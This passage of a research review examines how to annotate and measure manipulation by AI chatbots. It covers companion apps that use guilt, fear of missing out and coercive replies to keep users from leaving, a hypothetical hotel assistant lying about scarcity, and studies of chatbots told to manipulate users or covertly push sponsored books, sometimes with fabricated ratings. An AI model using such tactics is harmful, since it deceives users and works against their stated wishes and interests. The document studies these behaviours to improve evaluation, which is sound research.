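| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – | – |
| None | A neutral reply | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. Curiosity explained why the fear-of-missing-out tactic worked, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages, often to object. Expected enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out tactic worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

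Readers in the last experiment rated every tactic as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Yet those who saw the fear-of-missing-out reply were no more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable than those who saw the neutral reply. This fits the view that people can find a message manipulative without thinking it did much damage, although nobody asked them directly about the user's interests.

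De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics align with legal definitions of dark patterns, including the AI Act's language on manipulation. But the experiments would not be enough to show a breach of Article 5 under the Commission's guidelines, because they measured only a few extra minutes of chat, and the researchers leave psychological harm to future work. The Commission gives a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent as an example of possible significant harm, but it places an app that only makes users more engaged outside the ban.

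### What a goodbye reveals about the user's interests

An annotator who has only the transcript can best judge what the user wants now. A user who writes "I'm going to head off now" clearly wants to leave, and each of the six tactics works against that wish. In the experiment, the goodbye was weaker evidence because participants had to send one when their 15 minutes were up. Their responses to the manipulative reply are better evidence. The researchers coded 250 conversations that included such a response, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

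Fear of missing out complicates this judgment because it changes what the user wants. Every user in the fear-of-missing-out group whose conversation the researchers coded showed curiosity, often with a reply like "Sure what is it?" An annotator who looks only at the end of the conversation would see a willing user. The codebook should therefore require annotators to judge by what the user wanted before the message.

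Even that rule needs an exception for users who learn something worth staying for. De Freitas and colleagues define the tactic as prompting the user to stay for a potential benefit or reward, which would cover "Before you go, your train has been cancelled." The annotator has to read the next message to check whether the promised benefit was real, but the audit did not include any messages after the reply to the user's goodbye.

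The transcript gives much less evidence of what an informed user would want. One user may be leaving to put a child to bed, while another may be lonely and later feel glad of the extra conversation. In the five-and-fifteen-minute experiment, people who got the fear-of-missing-out reply expected to enjoy staying about as much as people who got a plain goodbye, with both groups averaging about 57 out of 100. This suggests that the reply didn't work by making people expect a better time, though satisfying their curiosity may be worth something too.

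Welfare is even harder to judge because it depends on the user's situation. Eighty extra seconds don't harm most people, but they could matter to someone who puts off sleep this way every night. Timestamps and records of past sessions would help an annotator tell these users apart, and the operator usually has both. If someone in crisis says goodbye in a way that suggests they may hurt themselves, keeping them talking while they get help could serve them better than respecting their wish to log off.

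Annotators may know more about the operator's interests than about the user's, since the business model is often public. But an operator can profit without harming the user, as a café owner does when customers are happy to linger. The contrast with Flourish is suggestive, but it rests on one app, and De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the tactics came from developers' instructions or emerged in training. An annotator could record the operator's conflict of interest in a separate field, mark the reply as working against a stated wish, and still answer "cannot tell" about the user's welfare.

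## Combining technique and legitimacy codes into a verdict

Once annotators have coded a message, it has one or more technique codes and a pass, a fail or a "cannot tell" on each of the three legitimacy criteria. An evaluator who wants to report how often a model manipulates people has to turn these codes into a single verdict. There are at least five ways to handle this:

- **Any-fails:** flag the message if it fails any criterion.
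- **All-fail:** flag it only if it fails all three.
- **Weighted:** give each criterion a weight, add up the weights of the criteria it fails, and flag it if the total reaches a threshold.
- **Technique-dependent:** let the technique decide how many failures it takes to flag the message.
- **Profile only:** report the three codes and give no verdict.

### Four hotel messages under each rule

Suppose a guest asks about a room for Friday, and the assistant replies, "Only two rooms left." The facts differ in four cases:

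- **True and helpful:** two rooms are left, and the guest needs one.
- **True but pressing:** two rooms are left and the guest needs one, but has asked for ten minutes to phone their partner. The assistant repeats the line every minute.
- **False and harmful:** forty rooms are empty. The guest has said that the trip may fall through, and the line pushes them into a non-refundable booking.
- **False but beneficial:** forty rooms are empty, but the guest keeps putting off the booking and the price doubles at midnight. The line gets them to book in time.

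Annotators code all four cases as scarcity, and the pressing case also as persistence. The two lies pass the rational agency check because the codebook covers false beliefs under the truthfulness code.

The table includes two weighted rules, both with a threshold of 0.4. One weights truthfulness at 0.5, rational agency at 0.3 and interests at 0.2, and the other swaps the weights for truthfulness and interests. The technique-dependent rule requires two failures for scarcity but only one for persistence, on the theory that persistence has fewer innocent uses.

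| Rule | True and helpful | True but pressing | False and harmful | False but beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | Fails nothing | Fails rational agency | Fails truthfulness and interests | Fails truthfulness |
| Any-fails | Clear | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| All-fail | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Weighted, truthfulness heaviest | Clear | Clear | Flag | Flag |
| Weighted, interests heaviest | Clear | Clear | Flag | Clear |
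| Technique-dependent | Clear | Flag | Flag | Clear |

The rules give the same verdict only for the true and helpful message. From the same codes, an evaluator could report that three of these four messages were manipulative or that none were, depending on the rule.

### Any failure or every failure

Some philosophical definitions of manipulation work like these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, which at first required either deception or pressure, and Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation contains elements of both. It objects that Greenspan's view excludes peer pressure that involves no false belief and misdirection that involves no pressure, though both can be manipulative. The same objection applies to all-fail, which clears the pressing message because it is true and the harmful lie because it is not pushy.

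The any-fails rule catches both, but it produces more false positives. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, warns that a definition of the form "this or that or the other" inherits the false positives of every criterion in it. For example, if a codebook uses the loose reading of "bypassing deliberation", an annotator has to flag the sincere warning about smoking, even if it passes the criteria for truthfulness and interests. The codebook writer can fix this only by tightening the criterion.

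The any-fails rule also flags the assistant that gives five true reasons to book a suite the guest will barely use. That seems fair if the verdict is "falls short of at least one standard", but not if it is "manipulative". Flagging only messages that fail on truthfulness or rational agency would make more sense for "manipulative". This narrower rule matches any-fails on the four hotel messages but does not flag the pitch for the suite.

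Whichever rule evaluators choose, they should keep the profile next to the verdict because different failures need different remedies. Klenk points out that a disclaimer may work against hidden influence but do nothing about other kinds.

A flagged message also may not be wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates cases where the presumption against manipulation doesn't apply, such as trickery in a game, from cases where something outweighs it, such as getting a terrorist to reveal where a bomb is. A chatbot that bluffs at poker has done nothing wrong, but an interrogator should still use an honest method if one is available. A codebook could record such reasons in a separate field.

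### Weights that nobody chose

The weighted rule resembles a view the philosopher Felicia Ackerman proposed in 1995. She thought "manipulation" was connected to a list of features, such as deceptiveness and pressure, none of which was necessary or sufficient. This approach allows for borderline cases, but somebody has to decide how much each feature counts.

If the codebook has no rule for combining the codes into a verdict, the judge will choose one without reporting it. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave language models the pass or fail results of two responses on five criteria and asked which response was better. They instructed the models to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the models had to withhold a verdict, and they were not allowed to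 use majority voting.

Six models without reasoning got all the easy cases right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the models chose the same response again in 577 cases. In all 577, that response had won on more criteria, so the banned majority rule would have picked it too.

Models with reasoning turned on almost never made this mistake (2 times in 9,720). But when GPT-6.1-sol read actual responses and had no rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 44% of 400 conflicting comparisons. In about two-thirds of the comparisons where it named a winner, it didn't state the assumption it needed to do so.

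Judging one message for manipulation differs from comparing two responses, but a judge asked for an overall verdict on conflicting codes must likewise supply its own rule for combining them. A majority rule would flag only the false and harmful message.

Pan and colleagues suggest declaring a range of acceptable weights and giving a verdict only when every weighting in the range produces it. Suppose each criterion can have a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and the threshold is still 0.4. The false and harmful message always scores at least 0.5, so the evaluator flags it. The pressing message and the beneficial lie can each score from 0.2 to 0.5, so the evaluator withholds a verdict on both. This seems right, since they are the two cases that depend on which criterion matters more.

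Narrowing the range of allowed weights produces more verdicts, but the added verdicts may be worse. Pan and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of AI conversations, which covered four criteria and an overall winner. Requiring the winner to be no worse on any criterion settled 78.0% of comparisons, and restricting the weights to between 0.2 and 0.4 raised this to 80.5%. Where the rater had picked an overall winner, the verdict contradicted that choice in 0.9% of the comparisons settled by the first method and 3.9% of those added by the second.

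### Letting the technique set the threshold

A rule that is stricter about techniques people seldom use innocently lets the technique code partly determine the verdict, which brings back some of the dependence on technique that the second axis was supposed to remove. Suppose two annotators both fail the pressing message on rational agency, but only one remembers to code it as persistence as well as scarcity. Under this rule, only that annotator's codes lead to a flag, although the two agree about everything that was wrong with the message.

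Thresholds also have a large effect on LLM judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching from a strict safety policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, almost all from unsafe to safe. Judges should respond to a change in policy, but moving the exceptions to a different place in the policy, which shouldn't have mattered, also changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. A codebook with a separate threshold for each of thirty techniques would have many more places where an irrelevant difference in layout could change a verdict.

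### Missing codes and missing verdicts

Each rule needs a policy for "cannot tell". Under any-fails, one failure is enough whatever the other codes are, so an evaluator can flag the pressing message without knowing how many rooms the hotel has. To clear a message, though, the evaluator needs a pass on all three criteria. If the assistant says "Only two rooms left" once and nobody can check the inventory, the evaluator should report that there isn't enough information for a verdict. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, a case that depends on something the annotator can't see, such as intent or the user's history, likewise counts as underdetermined or goes to adjudication.

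The profile-only approach goes further and gives no verdict. Anne Barnhill has argued that for many purposes in applied ethics, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. The profile records that feature. But a developer deciding whether to release a model still has to act on the results, and people who read a table of profiles will probably combine the codes in their heads, using weights they never state.

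### How errors add up

Combining codes also combines the annotators' mistakes. Suppose a message is acceptable on all three criteria, and an annotator wrongly fails it on each one 5% of the time, independently. The chance of no wrong failure is 0.95³, or about 86%, so an evaluator using the any-fails rule will flag about 14% of acceptable messages. If the annotator also misses 20% of real failures, the table shows how often each rule would lead to a flag, including a rule that requires two failures.

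| Rule | Acceptable message | One real failure | Three real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-fails | 14% | 82% | 99% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 8% | 90% |
| All-fail | 0.01% | 0.2% | 51% |

Any-fails is the only one of these rules that usually catches a message with one fault, and most hard cases have only one. But if faults are rare, most of its flags will be wrong. If 50 out of 1,000 messages had one fault each, the rule would produce about 41 correct flags and 135 false ones.

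Agreement also falls when criteria are combined. If two annotators match on each of three criteria 90% of the time, they match on the whole profile 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. They might still reach the same verdict with different profiles, for example if one fails the message on truthfulness and the other on interests. Evaluators should therefore report agreement on both the profile and the verdict.

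These calculations assume that a mistake or mismatch on one criterion doesn't affect the chance of one on another. If mistakes always fell on the same messages, the evaluator would wrongly flag 5% of acceptable messages, and if they never overlapped, 15%. Similarly, 90% of profiles would match if mismatches always fell on the same messages, and 70% if they never overlapped. The 14% and 73% figures are therefore close to the worst case.

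Real mistakes probably do overlap, because someone who dislikes a message may mark it down on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that language models scoring essays showed about as much halo as the more halo-prone of two groups of human raters, although the measure depended heavily on the calibration. Halo reduces the number of false flags, but it makes the profile less informative, since three failures may reflect a single impression. One precaution is to have the judge assess each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main runs.

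Error rates also vary by criterion. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that used checklists and accepted 10.4% of absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. An evaluator who knows the error rate for each criterion can see which definition to rewrite.

A majority vote among several LLM judges may help less than expected. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

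### When people judge the rule and when they judge its parts

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a verdict computed from correct codes is the verdict people would have given. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for simple rules in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They made up four codes of conduct, each listing three features, and an object broke a code of conduct if it had any of the features listed.

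| Setting | Features that break the code |
|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs, in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive |
| Comments, on a forum | Negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race; threats; obscene language |

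For each setting, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people in a "descriptive" group looked at each one and said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the any-of-three rule to each person's answers. Twenty people in a "normative" group saw the code, said whether the photograph or comment broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Each group made 40,000 judgements per setting.

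The two methods gave different results, although logically they should agree. On average, the share of people whose answers meant "violation" differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The rule usually produced more violations than people found when asked directly. The net difference was under 8 points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

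For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to say the feature was present when they were also judging whether the object broke the code, so the gap was not just a failure to apply the "any of three" rule. For example, people were apparently less likely to call a plate of food "high sugar" when that meant banning it from a school.

The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 38% of all meals, but on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

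Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the descriptive group didn't know what the features were for, since "large" could mean something different for a dog in a flat. They told a third group the context, for example that they were looking for dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The gap remained in all four settings, and for comments the share with significantly different verdicts rose from about 4% to 10%. In other checks, it made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after the features, or whether the question was about violating the code or complying with it.

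Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well the classifiers predicted people's direct verdicts on new objects. Classifiers trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate and more often found violations where people had found none. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

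The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation could harm someone, while a wrong description is only a mistake. People may also have been thinking about what the code was for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both people and language models consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording when they judge whether someone has broken it. For example, a greyhound breaks the wording of a rule against large dogs in flats, but it may sleep most of the day and cause none of the trouble the rule is meant to prevent.

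### Rules that require every feature

A computed verdict isn't always harsher than a direct one. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. It flagged 30.2% when asked a single overall question. The researchers also had it answer separately whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. When they required a yes to both, the figure fell to 21.8%. They think the single question led the model to flag anything that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone. Requiring two features seems to have lowered the total, much as accepting any of three may have helped raise it for the dogs and meals, although this study tested a language model and the other tested people.

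Splitting the question doesn't reliably make verdicts more accurate. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos had ten models classify hate speech both directly and by answering component questions, with fixed rules combining the answers. Over three datasets, the component questions significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. They helped one small model that had called almost every comment hateful, because it could now answer that a comment was abusive but not aimed at anyone's identity. On a fourth dataset, the share of hateful texts that another model detected fell from 76% to 17%. Paschalides and colleagues think the main advantage is that a reviewer can see which answer decided the verdict, though not whether that answer was right.

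### What this means for legitimacy codes

The findings of Balagopalan and colleagues count against computing a verdict from neutral features alone. Annotators can see in a transcript whether a message mentions low stock, sets a deadline or repeats an offer. But if people judge influence the way they judge dogs and meals, a rule that calls a message manipulative for doing any of these would flag many messages that people would excuse. It would also flag the true and helpful hotel message.

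The study is less clear evidence against a scheme that asks about legitimacy directly. An annotator who decides whether a message respected the guest's ability to reason is already making a normative judgement, which is closer to what the normative group did. Results from the comments setting weakly suggest that this helps. The features in that setting, such as obscenity and threats, were close to accusations, and only 3.5% of comments received significantly different verdicts, the lowest share of the four settings.

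But deriving an overall verdict from three criteria may have the same problem. An annotator might fail a message on interests because the suite was poor value, without meaning to accuse anyone of manipulation. And if annotators know that one failure leads to the label "manipulative", they may become more reluctant to record one, just as people became more reluctant to call a meal sugary. Two teams with identical criteria could then get different codes because only one had told its annotators about the rule.

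How far the results apply to manipulation is also uncertain. Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately left out features that depend on a person's intent, but judgements of rational agency may depend on why an operator chose a message. They also selected objects that arguably had at least one of the features, so the gaps may be smaller in an ordinary sample.

The direct verdict is not necessarily right either. Balagopalan and colleagues use it as the standard because they are interested in systems meant to reproduce human judgement, but they leave open which way of judging is correct. People who give a charming hotel assistant the benefit of the doubt may be making the mistake that separate criteria were meant to prevent.

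An evaluator can at least measure the gap by asking a second group of annotators for a direct verdict on a sample of the same messages. If the two verdicts differ mostly on messages like the beneficial lie, which the any-fails rule flags and the second group excuses, that would suggest the second group gives more weight to the guest's interests than the written rule does. The evaluator would then have to decide whether to change the rule or keep it and explain why.

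## How consistently people and AI judges apply the codes

The clearest test of whether two codes work better than one would be a randomized trial in which both groups of annotators code the same messages. One group would use a single list with labels like "false urgency", and the other would code technique and legitimacy separately. Researchers would then turn the second group's codes into verdicts by a fixed rule and check which group agreed more often. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments with dogs and school meals had a similar design, but they didn't involve attempts to influence anyone.

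The available evidence is therefore indirect. The studies differ in their texts, annotators and statistics as well as their codebooks, so one may report higher agreement than another for reasons unrelated to the number of codes.

### A single list of eight cues

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one list of cues in an evaluation with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with the model Gemini 3 Pro or read flip cards that argued for one side, and then rated it again. An LLM judge found cues in 30.3% of the model's policy responses when the researchers had told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal.

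On policy, the version of the model instructed to use the cues did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the other version, though both generally did better than the flip cards. If the cues were what changed people's minds, the instructed version should have been more persuasive. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where the model maligned another group or cast doubt on the participant's environment. No cue was significantly linked to what people did afterwards, such as signing a petition.

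Unreliable labels could explain why some of these links are weak, because random labelling errors usually push a correlation towards zero, but they would not normally turn a positive link negative. The model may instead have resorted to fear with people already resisting, as the charity persuaders may have done with guilt. "Appeal to fear" may also have covered both accurate and exaggerated warnings, and people may have responded to them differently.

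Akbulut and colleagues first tested the judge on clear examples of each cue being present or absent, which two to five professors had labeled. The judge was right on 94.8% of them. They then built a harder "challenge set", which had no obvious negatives, from up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labeled each response using written definitions, and the updated judge matched their labels only 57.3% of the time.

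The judge's precision on the challenge set was 0.699, meaning people agreed with about 70% of its flags. Its overall accuracy was lower, so it must have agreed with people less often on the responses it cleared. If the precision and accuracy figures both pool all eight cues, people saw the cue in more than 42% of the cleared responses. This fits the researchers' description of the judge as "conservative".

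Experts also labeled a small sample from the challenge set. Their alpha was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable representation of the cues than laypeople have. That may be true, but the evidence is weak, because an alpha of 0.15 is only a little better than chance and −0.046 is about what chance would produce. The sample also had few easy cases, which tends to lower alpha for everyone.

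Neither test set shows how many of the flags behind the 8.8% figure were correct. The clear-case results imply that the judge wrongly flagged roughly 5% of responses that did not contain the cue. If it did the same in real conversations, and its mistakes on the eight cues were independent, it would flag nearly a third of harmless responses for at least one cue. That is well above 8.8%, so its false-alarm rate was probably lower in real conversations than in the tests.

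The single label also doesn't show what people disagreed about. If the model warns that a high-speed railway would leave people without their local bus, annotators may disagree about whether that counts as a danger or about whether the model exaggerated it. An alpha of −0.046 doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Separate codes for influence among teenagers

*IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions. A language model wrote 1,021 short texts in Polish. In all but a few, someone tries to influence a teenager or a group of teenagers. Annotators then edited 563 of the texts to make them sound more realistic. There were 25 annotators, five from each of five groups: teenagers (aged 18 or 19), parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts. Nearly every text received one annotation from each group.

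Annotators marked which of 20 techniques appeared, such as flattery, guilt or "everyone knows it". They separately rated how clearly influence was present, how open the influencer was about their intention, and how serious the consequences of giving in might be. They also rated how strongly the target resisted and said whether the target gave in. On every question except the one about techniques, they could answer "hard to assess".

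| Code | Agreement | Measure | "Hard to assess" answers, out of 5,100 annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 0.359 | Jaccard similarity | Not offered |
| Presence of influence | 0.414 | Weighted kappa | 69 |
| Clarity of intention | 0.303 | Weighted kappa | 41 |
| Severity of consequences | 0.143 | Weighted kappa | 115 |
| Resistance | 0.680 | Weighted kappa | 1,393 |
| Whether the target gave in | 0.914 | Kappa | 2,032 |

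One of the texts shows how the technique figure works. A mother objects to her son Kuba wearing ripped jeans to school. She says that first impressions matter and that their family has always cared about appearance. Kuba replies that everyone wears them. A teenage annotator marked four techniques:

- fear and anxiety
- similarity
- anticipatory regret
- "that's how we do it here"

A communication expert marked the last two of these and "everyone knows it". Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number of distinct labels they used in total. Here it is 2/5, or 0.4, close to the average for the whole dataset.

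The expert's comment explains one of the mismatches. Kuba, the son, used "everyone knows it" to defend his jeans, so the two annotators may have agreed about what the mother was doing and differed only over whether to code the son's replies as well. One sentence in a codebook could settle whether to code them.

#### Why Jaccard similarity and kappa are not comparable

The table's scores for agreement on techniques (a Jaccard similarity of 0.359) and on whether influence is present (a kappa of 0.414) can't be compared directly, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but Jaccard similarity does not. If two annotators each picked three of the 20 techniques at random, their average Jaccard similarity would be about 0.09, and it would be higher if both favoured the same few techniques.

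The measures also treat near misses differently. The weighted kappa used here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. Jaccard similarity gives no credit for choosing a closely related technique.

The figures also cover different comparisons. The technique figure includes pairs in which one annotator saw no influence, whereas the figures for intention and severity include only pairs in which both annotators gave a rating. Szczęsny and colleagues have published their data, so someone could calculate a kappa for each technique and make a fairer comparison.

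#### When annotators declined to answer

When a text showed whether the target gave in, annotators agreed almost perfectly about it. The kappa for this question excludes "hard to assess" answers, which made up about 45% of the total, and covers only 603 of the 1,021 texts. Coverage is low partly because of how the researchers built the dataset, in which 300 texts are a single utterance with no reply.

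Severity shows the opposite pattern. Annotators almost never said it was hard to assess, although the text can't show what will happen to Kuba if he gives up his jeans. They guessed, and their ratings barely agreed. The teenage annotator rated the consequences "significant", mentioning low self-esteem, while the communication expert rated them "moderate". Offering a "cannot tell" option is apparently not enough to make people use it. A codebook probably also has to specify what evidence annotators need before giving a rating.

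Szczęsny and colleagues also asked for written descriptions of the intentions and consequences, and used a computer to measure how similar the descriptions were. In Polish, the average similarity was about 0.9 for both. This is weak evidence that people foresaw similar consequences and differed only over how bad they would be. Any two sentences about the same mother and the same jeans would probably score fairly high, and there is no chance level to compare the figure with.

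None of these questions is about whether the influence was legitimate. The closest are clarity of intention, which resembles the hidden-influence test of respect for rational agency, and severity, which relates to the target's interests. Both had low agreement. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in outlook, because the researchers deliberately chose groups that might see things differently. For example, a parent and a teenager who disagree about Kuba's jeans may both be applying the codebook correctly.

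### When people agree on the verdict but not the tactic

One might expect people to agree more about what a message does than about whether it is manipulative. In one study of chatbots, the reverse happened. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, had language models write conversations in which a chatbot tries to steer a user towards a product, a vote or a personal decision. In most of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to use one of seven tactics from a list by Noggle. In the rest, it had to be either persuasive or simply helpful. Annotators rated each conversation for every tactic and for whether the chatbot was manipulative in general. Three people rated each of 100 conversations, which gave these results:

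| Label | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative in general | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging (undermining someone's confidence) | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The second coefficient, Gwet's AC1, also corrects for chance agreement, but its estimate of that agreement is much lower than alpha's or kappa's when nearly all the answers are the same. In the earlier example, where two annotators each flagged 10 of 100 messages and kappa was 0.44, the estimate is 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) for AC1 and 82% for kappa, so AC1 is 0.88.

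So the wide gap for emotional blackmail probably means that annotators seldom used the label and often disagreed when they did. Contro and colleagues prefer AC1 because their data are so unbalanced. For an evaluator who wants to rely on the flags themselves, alpha seems more informative, because AC1 gives a lot of credit for agreeing that something is absent. (Gaslighting is odd, because alpha should not be higher than AC1 if both come from the same yes-or-no labels. The researchers may have calculated alpha from the original seven-point ratings.)

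Annotators may have found the general verdict easy for reasons that would not carry over to ordinary conversations. Chatbots were instructed to manipulate in about 80% of the conversations and to be helpful in another 10%. Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations with instructions to manipulate and 10% of those with instructions to be helpful. They could have reached the same verdict by noticing that a chatbot was being pushy, without identifying the tactic. Honest messages about limited stock would have been a harder test.

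The tactic labels weren't neutral either. Contro and colleagues chose tactics that would be hard to justify using, so each label combined a description with an accusation. When the researchers asked the chatbot for gaslighting, annotators found it 92% of the time, the highest rate for any tactic. But they also found it in 56% of the conversations where the chatbot only had to be persuasive. The more likely explanation is that at least some annotators used the word for ordinary contradiction and others did not, though some of those chatbots may really have made users doubt their own minds.

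#### Asking for the verdict first

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) codes whether a dialogue is manipulative separately from which techniques it contains. Three students read each of 4,000 film dialogues and said whether it contained manipulation. Those who said yes then chose up to three of 11 techniques. Agreement on the yes-or-no question was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

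A dialogue got a technique label only if at least two annotators chose that technique. Based on the dataset's published totals, about 23% of the dialogues that a majority considered manipulative got no technique label, as did about 13% of those that all three annotators considered manipulative. In these cases, annotators agreed that the dialogue was manipulative but not on which technique it used, although some may have chosen "cannot decide".

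Judging legitimacy first makes the technique code less useful. If an annotator decides that a character's threat of a deadline is fair, nobody records that the character used urgency. The dataset therefore can't show how often people agree about a technique when it is used honestly.

Later studies with similar questions also found moderate agreement. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students judged group conversations and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigning innocence. That makes sense, because annotators can recognize anger from the words, but they need to know what a person did to tell whether the innocence is feigned. For *CLAIM* (2025), four researchers labeled techniques in courtroom dialogues and reached an alpha of 0.41.

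Agreement can be much higher when the task is narrow. De Freitas and colleagues reported an alpha of at least 0.91 for every companion app. Their coders only had to sort single replies to a goodbye, and most of the tactics are easy to recognise from the wording, as in "No, you're not going." They also analysed only the replies on which both coders agreed, so disputed replies don't affect their results.

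### Checking claims against a catalogue

Truthfulness may be easier to code consistently than these figures suggest, if annotators have something to check against. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of the people using it chose one, compared with 22.4% of people using the search page.

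The annotators then coded how the chatbot had described each book, using 11 strategies. Some of the strategies are partly judgements about truthfulness. "Embellishment" covers plausible praise from critics or readers that nobody could verify from the catalogue. "Hard fabrication" covers praise that the catalogue contradicts, such as a rating of 4.5 stars for a book with 3.6. Annotators saw each book's real rating, number of reviews, genres and official description next to the chatbot's version.

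Two of the researchers and three AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) independently coded 75 descriptions. The table shows the kappas for eight strategies and the average across all strategies for which a kappa could be calculated.

| Strategy | Kappa, two researchers | Kappa, three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification (more enthusiasm than the catalogue warrants) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
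| Hard fabrication | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Personalisation | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Social proof | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Embellishment | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Active hedging (caveats that put the user off) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Negative embellishment | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Understated description | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The researchers agreed perfectly about fabrications, but that result probably rests on very few cases because the chatbots rarely fabricated anything. The same rarity makes the models look less consistent than they were, because disagreeing on only six of the 75 descriptions was enough to lower their kappa to 0.56. The people and the models agreed completely about false criticism of a book because none of them found any.

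Because the models sometimes disagreed, Salvi and colleagues counted a strategy only if all three models found it. These combined labels matched the researchers' shared labels well, with an average kappa of 0.88, and perfectly for hard fabrication. For embellishment, requiring unanimity produced no false flags but missed a quarter of the cases that both researchers had found.

Two other features of the study probably raised agreement. The researchers who tested the codebook had spent several rounds writing it together, so they shared an understanding that a newcomer with only the written definitions would lack. The codebook also had a rule that the models should not code a strategy when in doubt. Yue and colleagues gave their judge nearly the opposite instruction, not to give zeros lightly. Either rule can make annotators more consistent by having them resolve doubtful cases the same way,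 but the two rules would produce very different estimates of how often a model manipulates people.

People found "understated description", where the chatbot describes a book so flatly that it sounds unappealing, the hardest strategy to code. This strategy was also one of the two most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The flat descriptions may all have been true, but they are suspicious because, in the main persuasion condition, the chatbot gave them to unsponsored books 42 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones.

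Salvi and colleagues could find that pattern because they applied the same codes to every book and then compared sponsored with unsponsored books. Annotators judged only whether a description was flat, not whether it was unfair. The evidence of unfairness came from the sponsorship records. This suggests that in a two-axis scheme, a fact from outside the transcript can sometimes largely replace a legitimacy code, so annotators don't have to agree on a moral question.

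### Judges that find too many techniques or too few

AI judges can also differ in how readily they identify any technique at all. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how often language models use persuasive techniques without being asked to. They simulated 6,000 conversations on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and looked for 40 techniques in the replies.

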